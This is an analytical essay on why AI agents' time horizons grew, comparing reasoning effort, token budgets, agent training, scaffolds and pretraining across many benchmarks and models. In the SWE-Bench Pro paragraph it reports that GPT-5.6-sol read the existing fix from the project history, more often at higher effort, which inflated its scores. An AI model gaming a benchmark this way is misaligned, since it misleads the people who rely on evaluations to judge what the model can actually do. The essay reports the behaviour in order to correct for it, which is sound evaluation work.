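*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison. It ran o4-mini at low and high effort, and three Claude models with thinking off and on, on tasks that included repairing software, browsing the web and handling airline customers. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, more effort left accuracy the same or lowered it. However, the Claude models' thinking budget was small, at 4,096 tokens, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its budgets.

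*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) might seem to explain why thinking would hurt agents. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read about 4,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and score each from 0 to 10 for how much it relied on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the computer. An agent could score high by continuing to plan without acting, issuing several dependent commands at once, or declaring the job done without running a test. Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs, and reasoning models scored higher on average than ordinary ones.

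But o1 did less "overthinking" in this sense when it thought more. Its average overthinking score was 2.43 at high effort and 2.77 at low effort, and it fixed 29.1% of the bugs at high effort, compared with 21.0% at low effort. More thinking seems to have made o1 somewhat better at using feedback. Switching to OpenAI's built-in function calling made a bigger difference, with o1 at high effort fixing 47.7%. The correlation across models may also exist because failure causes overthinking, since an agent that is failing for some other reason has more occasion to give up or keep replanning.

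### Current models on mathematics and agent tasks

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varied the effort of eight newer models on both kinds of test. The mathematics test was the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, with ten attempts at each. The agent tests were 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software changes from SWE-Bench Pro. Seven of the models also let users turn thinking off, and their average scores were as follows.

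| Setting | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 43% | 58% | 48% |
| Lowest thinking setting | 85% | 58% | 50% |
| Highest setting tested | 96% | 69% | 57% |

In mathematics, turning thinking on at its lowest setting brought most of the improvement. On the agent tests, the lowest setting made almost no difference on average, and the highest added about ten points. GPT-5.6-terra went from 7% to 97% on the AIME but only from 61% to 74% on Terminal-Bench. The small effect of the lowest setting on the agent tests also fits the earlier result from Kapoor and colleagues, whose "high" setting allowed the Claude models little thinking.

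METR's success formula gives a rough idea of what the gain on Terminal-Bench would mean for a time horizon. If the success rate on the same tasks rises from p₁ to p₂, the horizon grows by

$$\frac{1}{\beta \ln 2}\left[\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right]$$

doublings, where β is the steepness of the curve. With the values of β from METR's tests of the updated DeepSeek models, 0.65 and 0.94, going from 58% to 69% is worth between 0.7 and 1 doubling. That is slightly more than the half doubling that separated DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek-V3. It is small beside the growth since 2024, when horizons went from minutes to hours.

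Individual results vary widely around these averages. Each agent task ran only once at each setting, so a single model's score can easily be off by ten points. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75% on Terminal-Bench with thinking off, 57% at low effort and 75% again at the highest setting. At extra high effort, GPT-5.6-sol failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. However, Sun and colleagues found in a separate test with repeated runs that such losses were about as common as chance would produce. Terminal-Bench also has time limits, and SWE-Bench Pro counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure, so both benchmarks' rules count against a model that thinks for longer.

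In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history can contain the fix that the agent is supposed to write. GPT-5.6-sol looked at that fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues removed the history, limited internet access and ran the tests again, which produced the version labeled "corrected" in the table. Averaged over all eight models, going from the lowest thinking setting to the highest added 26 points in the original version and 8 in the corrected one, so most of the apparent benefit of more thinking probably came from finding the existing fix.

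### Why agents respond differently

An agent with thinking off is less restricted than a model that has to answer a mathematics problem in one go, because it can still write notes and commands, read the results, and continue from there. The record of those commands and outputs can preserve intermediate results much as a chain of thought does. On the agent tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna made an average of 21.5 calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort, so it was partly replacing thinking with extra calls.

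More thinking also changes what agents do, and the effect depends on the task. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) finds that on τ²-bench, a test of customer service, agents at higher effort use more tokens over about the same number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, they also take more turns. Sun and colleagues found that agents at higher effort checked their own work more, whether they passed or failed the task.

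More thinking sometimes leads a model to take fewer useful actions. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On tasks where the agent had to notice a problem that nobody had assigned to it, Kimi's success rate fell from 52% to 27%. It wrote 26% more but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, and it read less of the shared files that contained the problem.

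More thinking helps a lot on other agent tasks. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to complete five tasks in a row. More effort raised the share of complete runs from 55% to 100% in the basic version and from 10% to 90% in a harder one. When more effort doesn't help, the tasks may be too easy. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got the same score at all five effort levels on two software projects, but it already had full marks at the default setting.

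### More thought or more work

A larger total token budget lets an agent work for longer without thinking more at each step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) kept six models at high effort, with up to 16,000 thinking tokens per call, and varied how long they could continue. When the transcript grew too long, the software replaced earlier turns with a summary.

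| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

Agent tasks seem to gain much less than mathematics here, mostly because their usual budgets were already large. Over a similar range of budgets, the gains are about the same. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and that a larger budget improved it by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions.

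Some of these gains come from retries. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right. In half of the runs, the models also received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. A larger budget therefore works partly like a larger k in pass@k. Ordinary users rarely have such a reliable way to check answers.

The effect on time horizons can be large. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models' 80% horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon grew sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings, with 20 times the tokens. That is far more than the rough estimate for the effect of effort on Terminal-Bench. Long tasks need many tokens however well a model reasons, so a small budget cuts off the longest ones first. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20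 hours, and no model finished it with less than 30 million tokens.

Mathematics and agent tasks therefore both benefit from more computation when a model is used. A little thinking in one response gives most of the gain on the AIME, while agents benefit more from being able to continue over many turns. The AIME is only a stand-in for deduction depth, but the running-sum experiment suggests that depth responds similarly, since thinking greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn. Limiting thinking lowers both depth and horizons, as the claim predicts, but it lowers horizons much less.

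Reinforcement learning may still matter for horizons. The models in these experiments keep their trained weights when thinking is off, so changing the effort setting can't isolate the effect of that training. The training may also have taught them to make good use of a long run. AISI found that since November 2025, leading models have been able to use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual on cybersecurity tasks. For models released over the past year, the best horizons also grew about 60% faster when AISI measured them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Newer models have evidently become better at sustaining useful work, a skill they have little chance to practise on self-contained mathematics problems.

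## Training on agent tasks and better scaffolding

Agent-specific training and better scaffolding are alternative explanations to the narrow version of the claim, because either could lengthen time horizons without changing deduction depth. For example, an agent will fix more bugs if it learns to rerun a failing test after every edit, or if its scaffold reruns the test automatically, but neither change would help it solve a logic problem.

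### Training a model to act

Old bugs in public projects make good tasks for training a model to repair software, because the people who fixed them often also wrote tests.

1. The developer builds an environment. This is a sandbox, an isolated computer that holds the project as it stood before the fix. The model receives the original bug report, and the tests fail until someone repairs the bug.
2. The model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns, and sees the output of each command before choosing the next.
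3. When the model stops, a program runs the tests on the code as the model left it. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail, whatever route the model took.
4. The model attempts the same task several times, and an algorithm such as GRPO makes the actions in the successful runs more probable.

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes environments of this kind, which the team built from bug reports and code changes on GitHub. Moonshot's system can run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder in 20,000 parallel environments, according to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). Running many tasks together keeps expensive processors busy while some sandboxes wait for slow programs. Moonshot also pauses unusually long runs and resumes them in the next round of training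 so they don't hold up the rest.

Developers can also invent environments. The Alice AI Team at Yandex used a pipeline that generates databases, tools for finding and changing their records, and tasks that need many such changes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 averaged about 27 steps per hard task and solved 32% of the hard tasks at least once in four attempts. Adding tasks from new subject areas improved results more than adding similar tasks in the same areas.

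### One reward for many turns

A model answering a mathematics problem writes one continuous piece of text, with no outside input as it writes. An agent makes dozens of decisions, with output from the environment in between, and still gets a single reward at the end. If a coding agent finds the bug in its third turn but breaks something else in its thirtieth, the failed tests count against both turns. Working out which actions deserve the reward is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as tasks get longer.

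A simple calculation shows how much harder. Suppose a run contains n independent choices, each between two equally likely options, and all the choices matter equally. Let δ be the amount by which the better option raises the chance of success. Together, the choices can't account for more variation than there is in the pass-or-fail result, which means that

$$\delta \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Each choice can change the chance of success by up to 50 percentage points in a task with four choices, but by only up to 10 points in a task with 100. The number of runs needed to detect a difference δ grows with 1/δ², so at these limits the longer task needs about 25 times as many runs, and each run also takes longer. This is only a rough guide because real choices depend on one another.

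One remedy is to reward useful intermediate steps, as Yuan, Xu and colleagues did with puzzle games. According to the survey, this can improve credit assignment. But even the broad version of the claim covers only rewards for results, so it doesn't include any gains from rewarding steps.

Moonshot trained K2 to imitate successful agent runs before it used reinforcement learning. To produce those runs, it collected more than 3,000 real software tools, invented over 20,000 others, and had AI models play the users and agents. Another model judged each run against a list of requirements, and Moonshot kept the ones that passed. Reinforcement learning therefore can't explain all of K2's skill as an agent.

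### Kimi K2

Kimi K2 Instruct, which Moonshot released in July 2025, helps separate the effects of agent-specific training from those of long reasoning because it answers without extended thinking. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot set a token budget for each type of task, then cut off and penalized responses that exceeded it. K2 could still write out some reasoning, and most of Moonshot's tests allowed up to 8,192 tokens per response.

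DeepSeek-V3-0324, the March 2025 version of V3, is a useful comparison because it is also an ordinary model with a similar architecture. The scores below come from Moonshot's tests.

| Test | Kimi K2 | V3-0324 | K2's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom customer service | 65.8% | 32.5% | 33.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, acting with tools | 65.8% | 38.8% | 27.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, one written repair | 51.8% | 36.6% | 15.2 |
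| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 53.7% | 46.9% | 6.8 |
| ZebraLogic (grid puzzles) | 89.0% | 84.0% | 5.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.5% | 46.7% | 2.8 |
| AutoLogi (logic puzzles) | 89.5% | 88.9% | 0.6 |

K2's largest leads were on tests that require many turns, although it led by only 1.5 points on the retail part of τ²-bench. R1 showed nearly the opposite pattern, with a much larger lead over V3 on LiveCodeBench than on SWE-bench Verified. Both models therefore seem to have gained most on the kind of work they were trained on. Differences in scaffolding exaggerate this contrast somewhat, because R1's SWE-bench score came from Agentless, a scaffold that takes a model through fixed stages instead of letting it choose its own actions. On Moonshot's single-repair test, which also uses Agentless, K2 led by 15 points, compared with 27 when the models could choose their own actions.

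The two forms of SWE-bench Verified also help separate a model's ability to write a fix from its ability to act. None of the models below used extended thinking.

| Model | One written repair | Acting with tools | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% | +22.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | +14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | +13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 36.6% | 38.8% | +2.2 |
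| Qwen3-235B | 39.4% | 34.4% | −5.0 |

Some models did much better when they could run commands and see the results, while Qwen3-235B did worse. Its single-attempt repairs were about as good as GPT-4.1's, so the gap between them as agents probably comes from skill at running commands and using the results. Agent-specific training is an obvious candidate, though these models differ in other ways too. Claude's score with tools comes from Anthropic's own tests, which may have used a better scaffold.

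K2 shows that a model can become a strong agent without long chains of thought, but it doesn't isolate the effect of agent-specific training. Its reinforcement learning also covered mathematics, science and logic puzzles, including Sudoku. Its base model was stronger than DeepSeek-V3 Base, scoring 70% against 62% on the MATH problems and 80% against 66% on a set of programming tests.

Later models are harder to use this way. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and their contemporaries as increasingly able to alternate between reasoning and actions over long sequences. When a developer trains both together, the model's scores don't show how much each contributed.

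### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024

Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, four months before it released a model with extended thinking. The new version was a better agent. AWS's announcement, *Anthropic’s upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and computer use* (2024), gives Anthropic's figures. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33% to 49%. On TAU-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, the score rose from 36.0% to 46.0% on airline customer-service tasks and from 62.6% to 69.2% on retail ones.

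METR's estimate of Claude's time horizon grew from 18 to 29 minutes between the two versions, or two-thirds of a doubling. That is slightly more than the half doubling between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, though both estimates are very uncertain. METR used the same scaffold for both versions of Claude, so better scaffolding can't explain the growth.

Anthropic reported particularly strong gains in agentic coding and tool use. Its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also describes the updated model operating a computer by interpreting screenshots and issuing commands. The model probably needed practice or examples of some kind to learn this.

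However, Anthropic has not published the training recipe. Outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning the update involved, whether the training tasks resembled METR's, or whether the two model versions share a base model. The improvement would support the broad version of the claim if it came from rewards for finished tasks, but imitation of good runs or better pretraining could also have produced it.

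### Training on software repairs

The effects of the training are easier to see in open experiments. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on real bug reports. The model received a report and the full contents of the relevant files, reasoned about the problem, and wrote a repair. A badly formatted answer scored −1. Any other answer scored between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its text matched the repair the project's developers had accepted. The model didn't run code during training, so it practised software work but not working as an agent.

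Wei and colleagues then gave each model the right files from SWE-bench Verified and asked for one repair. The last column is the share of bugs fixed divided by the share of answers in the correct format.

| Training | Correct format | Bugs fixed | Fixed when format was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| Imitation of worked examples | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
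| Reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

Reinforcement learning increased the number of repairs more than sixfold, but most of this gain probably came from learning the edit format. The original model rarely wrote a usable edit. Its usable edits worked more often than the trained models' did, perhaps because it got the format right mainly on easy bugs. Reinforcement learning's five-point lead over imitation is better evidence of improved reasoning, because both trained models almost always got the format right.

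The form of the reward also affected how much the model improved. In another run, Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the accepted repair. The model improved less, and the average reward stayed near zero because programmers can fix most bugs in many ways. Running tests avoids this problem, since any working repair passes, but it requires a working environment for every task, which is much harder to supply at scale than text.

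DeepSWE (Luo et al., 2025) took that further step. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports that its only reward was verified completion of the software task, and that it had leading results among open systems on tests like SWE-bench. Its training is a nearly pure example of the kind the broad version describes.

More recent work suggests that reasoning and agent training help each other. The Alice AI Team gave the same agent fine-tuning to two copies of its model, one from before and one from after a final stage of pretraining on worked reasoning and agent runs.

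| Test | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 31.0% | 54.2% |
| VitaBench | 15.7% | 23.6% |
| τ²-bench | 69.1% | 73.8% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 67.8% | 69.2% |

In separate experiments, adding examples of software agents at work raised one software score by 3 points and another by 7. If those gains carry over, much of the 23-point rise on SWE-bench Verified came from the rest of the training stage, probably from the worked reasoning. This is some evidence that reasoning training helped, although the team also found that reasoning examples were not enough without tool use. The stage used imitation, so this is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

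### Whether agent training deepens deduction

If practice on agent tasks also deepened deduction, that training alone could have caused both gains. SWE-RL offers a partial test, because its reinforcement learning used no mathematics or logic problems. The model's score on MATH rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but the original model often lost marks for how it formatted its answers. With more lenient marking, the score rose from 70.9% to 73.7%.

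The gain was larger on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict a short program's output or find an input that produces a given output. Tracing a program line by line is fairly similar to deduction, since each value depends on earlier ones. Accuracy on outputs rose from 61.9% to 75.5%, and on inputs from 60.5% to 71.6%. The model trained by imitation reached 75.1% and 68.4%, so reinforcement learning added only a little beyond what imitation could achieve.

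Other results are no more encouraging. K2 was trained on logic puzzles but barely beat V3-0324 on AutoLogi, though both scores were near 90%, which left little room for a difference. In an earlier test of search agents, reinforcement learning did not change the number of mathematics problems they could solve.

*Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) found that models trained to use a code interpreter only on mathematics problems could apply that skill to other kinds of reasoning. This training lies between the narrow version and agent-specific training, because the problems are self-contained but the model acts and sees the results. The finding doesn't show whether training on tasks such as software projects would improve deduction without tools.

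None of these tests grades problems by depth. A developer could run a better test by evaluating one model on METR's tasks and ProLong's fixed-length problems before and after training like DeepSWE's.

### How much a scaffold can add

Anthropic warns that the same model's SWE-bench score can vary significantly with the scaffold. For example, Wei and colleagues list GPT-4o at 23.2% on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its actions, and at 38.8% with Agentless. Anthropic reported 49% for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Princeton's leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified* lists 38% from a single run.

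METR's success formula gives a rough idea of what GPT-4o's difference would mean for a time horizon. GPT-4o's 50% and 80% horizons imply a steepness of about 0.82, so a rise from 23.2% to 38.8% is worth

$$\frac{1}{0.82 \times \ln 2}\left[\ln\frac{0.388}{0.612} - \ln\frac{0.232}{0.768}\right] \approx 1.3$$

doublings. That is more than twice the gain from V3 to R1, with no change to the model's weights. SWE-bench tasks differ from METR's, however, so the conversion could be well off.

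Some scaffolds also use more computation. Wei and colleagues' scaffold has the model write many candidate repairs and tests, then uses the tests to choose a repair. Their trained model fixed 33.6% of bugs with 20 candidate repairs and 41.0% with 500. The scaffold and test-time compute together produced this gain.

Scaffolds seem to matter less for models that can already work as agents. Agentless compensated for GPT-4o's weaknesses by fixing the order of steps, whereas K2 scored 14 points higher when it chose its own steps. A model that has learned to plan, test and revise no longer needs software to make it do so, so agent-specific training may have replaced some of what scaffolds used to provide.

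### METR's test of commercial scaffolds

Many programmers suspected that METR was underestimating models by testing them with its own simple scaffolds. METR (2026) checked this by testing Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, the commercial coding products built for those models.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Commercial scaffold | How often the commercial one won |
|---|---|---|---|
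| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe adds the planning and rating steps that METR also used with DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Codex is also a loop, but has a better tool for editing files, while Claude Code can start extra agents to search or plan. Both come with much longer instructions, including advice to keep a to-do list. The last column gives the share of bootstrap samples (random redrawings of the data) in which the commercial scaffold produced the longer horizon. A figure near 50% indicates a tie, and neither difference was statistically significant.

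METR looked for reasons the products might have done badly. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, in case it needed more, barely changed its time horizon. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 with Codex often ended by offering more help, though there was no user to respond. People normally use these products interactively, so the products may suit everyday programming better than METR's unattended tasks.

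The test could easily have missed a modest benefit. METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 is about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). Using the same tasks for both scaffolds removes only some of this noise. But METR had also tried Claude Code with two earlier models and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and saw no major improvement, so a large advantage for commercial scaffolds looks unlikely on tasks of this kind.

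### Scaffolds along METR's trend line

METR's data list a scaffold called Modular for GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one called Duet for o1-preview and one called Flock for o1. This complicates the claim, because the rise in horizon from 9 minutes for GPT-4o to 39 for o1, a gain of 2.1 doublings, reflects a change of scaffold as well as a change of model.

It is unclear how much the scaffold contributed, because METR chose the one that seemed to suit each model. METR staff first developed Triframe for o1-preview and regard it as mostly tuned to reasoning models in general. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also did better when METR switched it from Modular to Triframe. If GPT-4o would have gained as much from a new scaffold on METR's tasks as it did on SWE-bench, the models themselves would account for only about 0.8 of the 2.1 doublings. That estimate is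 probably too low, since Modular worked well for most leading models of the time.

This problem doesn't affect the Claude models. The horizon grew by about 1.7 doublings from GPT-4o to the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the scaffold was Modular throughout. Changes of scaffold therefore can't explain the fast growth among ordinary models in 2024.

Better scaffolding may have contributed up to about one doubling at the step to o1, but it explains even less of the longer trend. METR tested GPT-4o with Modular and Opus 4.5 with ReAct, two simple scaffolds that it describes as very similar. Opus 4.5's horizon is about five hours, more than 30 times GPT-4o's, or at least five doublings.

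### What agent training could explain

Agent-specific training could account for much more, though no experiment has measured its share in a leading model. K2's lead over V3-0324 on SWE-bench Verified, 65.8% to 38.8%, gives a rough idea of the possible size. With V3-0324's steepness of 0.94, that lead is worth about 1.7 doublings of the task horizon. About one doubling already appears when the models write a single repair, and K2's better base model probably accounts for some of it. The remaining 0.75 appears only when the models work as agents, so it is the part most likely to come from practice with tools.

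More training on agent tasks doesn't always bring a jump in task horizon. OpenAI developed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max especially for coding agents, and METR put its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR called the result on-trend. GPT-5 could already use tools well, so this comparison shows the effect of further specialization, which may be much smaller than the effect of a model's first agent training.

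Rewarding an agent for finishing a task is outcome-based reinforcement learning, so the part of these gains that came from such rewards supports the broad version. That part also weakens the narrow version, because training R1 on self-contained problems did little to make it a better agent, while K2 became a good agent with short chains of thought. The Yandex results still allow a smaller role for training on self-contained problems, which may lengthen horizons considerably once a model has also learned to use tools.

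## Larger and better pretraining

Pretraining could explain both gains, whereas agent-specific training and scaffolding could mainly explain longer time horizons. A base model that predicts text better should make fewer mistakes per step, whether the step is an inference in a proof or a command in a terminal. In the running-sum task, for example, larger models kept an accurate total for many more turns without chain-of-thought.

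A better base model should also get more out of reinforcement learning, because GRPO needs some correct answers to reinforce. If better pretraining raises the success rate on a hard problem from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the share of 16-answer groups that contain a correct answer rises roughly ninefold, from about 1.6% to 15%.

If pretraining was the main cause of the speed-up, ordinary models with more pretraining should have kept up with reasoning models. Pretraining should also have improved faster in 2024 and 2025 than before. Neither seems to have happened, at least at OpenAI.

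### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a useful test of what pretraining can do because OpenAI made the model much larger but did not train it to reason at length. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a forum post, puts GPT-4.5's training compute at about ten times GPT-4's.

The table compares it with three other OpenAI models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. The losses come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published. The index scores are from Epoch AI, and the time horizons are from METR's original tasks.

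| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 128.8 | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137.6 | Longer than GPT-4o's, shorter than o1's |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.7 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 147.1 | 94 minutes |

In preliminary tests, METR found that GPT-4.5 had a longer horizon than GPT-4o but a shorter one than o1 or the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR later estimated that Claude model's horizon at 29 minutes, so GPT-4.5's was probably between GPT-4o's 9 minutes and 29 minutes.

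GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in both columns, which suggests that pretraining is a common cause. But o1 improved more in both, with the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. On the index, GPT-4.5 gained 8.8 points, o1 gained 13.9 and o3 gained 18.3. If ten times the compute adds 8.8 points, and scores rise with the logarithm of compute, OpenAI would have needed about 40 times GPT-4o's compute to match o1 by pretraining alone, and about 120 times to match o3. This rough calculation assumes that GPT-4o took about as much compute as GPT-4, and it attributes all of GPT-4.5's gain to compute, including any benefit from better methods. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute of the early reasoning models.

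The index is only a rough proxy for deduction depth, and it leans towards mathematics and programming, where reasoning models do best. But Epoch AI notes that o1 and two versions of o3-mini also beat GPT-4.5 outside those subjects, on AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers.

GPT-4.5 scored 3.3 points higher on the index than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet had a shorter time horizon. Neither is a reasoning model, so something else must have made Claude the better agent, plausibly agent-specific training. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI was disappointed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller model. METR's horizon estimates have wide confidence intervals, though, so the ranking of GPT-4.5 and Claude is less certain than the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3.

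### What pretraining loss adds

Training compute shows how large a pretraining run was, but not how good the result was. A developer can also improve a base model with better data or a better design, and pretraining loss should pick up both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The base model reads a text it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is

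$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.904), or 40.5%. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 corresponds to 41.6%.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of its own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer replied two weeks later with his company's curve. His post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's post, reports that writing a chain of thought does not lower loss either. Loss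 therefore comes close to isolating pretraining's contribution.

Pretraining's contribution to the step from GPT-4o to o3 looks tiny. The loss fell by 0.002 while the time horizon grew tenfold. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 8.8 points. At that rate, a fall of 0.002 would add about 0.6 points, but o3 gained 18.3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The losses alone can't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, because imitation of worked examples, longer thinking and practice with tools would also leave the base model's loss unchanged.

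Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. oaoage reports that the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index. Their time horizons in METR's original tests were 18, 29 and 59 minutes. These figures make it much less likely that better pretraining explains the October 2024 update's improvement as an agent. They also fit the assumption, which both Epoch AI and Ord needed for their calculations, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much the same base as its predecessor.

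In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that, with the exception of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

These numbers may be unreliable. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of its curve is an artefact of measurement. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which could hide some improvement between those two models, though probably not between GPT-4o and o3.

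A harder problem is that a base model might become better at reasoning without becoming much better at predicting OpenAI's code. If a developer added thousands of worked logic problems near the end of pretraining, the model could learn how to lay out a proof while its loss on code barely changed. This is a realistic possibility, because the Yandex team's final stage of pretraining on worked reasoning and agent runs greatly improved later performance on software repairs. The flat losses are therefore good evidence against a large general improvement in OpenAI's base models before 2026, but weaker evidence against a targeted one.

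### Training compute in 2024 and 2025

Estimates of training compute also suggest that pretraining grew too slowly to explain the speed-up. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. At that rate, GPT-5 would have taken 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, by Transformer's figures. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

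Other leading models fit the same pattern as GPT-5. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most about 1.6 times a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but those runs didn't reliably produce the best models. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming its competitors.

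Epoch AI uses round numbers to explain why OpenAI would make a smaller model. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train afterwards. If reasoning methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance by a factor of ten, the same $2 million of later training could bring a $20 million base model up to GPT-4.5's level. OpenAI could have applied those methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time and experiments than the company could manage under pressure from its rivals. On this account, pretraining grew slowly partly because reinforcement learning offered developers a better return.

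Compute estimates can miss improvements in method. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The compute used for the best models has grown much more slowly, so most of their progress came from something other than larger training runs. But the sixfold figure combines every kind of improvement, from cleaner pretraining data to reasoning training, without separating their contributions.

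The estimates also count only the final training run. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the large model's compute should then count towards the smaller one's total. If developers did this often, large-scale pretraining contributed more to the small models of 2025 than their own training compute indicates.

### How pretraining and reinforcement learning interact

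It is hard to study how the stages of training work together in commercial models, because outsiders don't know what the pretraining data contained. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem with a fully controlled set-up, in which the researchers choose the training data for each stage. With total compute held fixed, spending some of it on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems outside the training distribution. Reinforcement learning therefore achieved more per unit of compute when mid-training had prepared the model for it.

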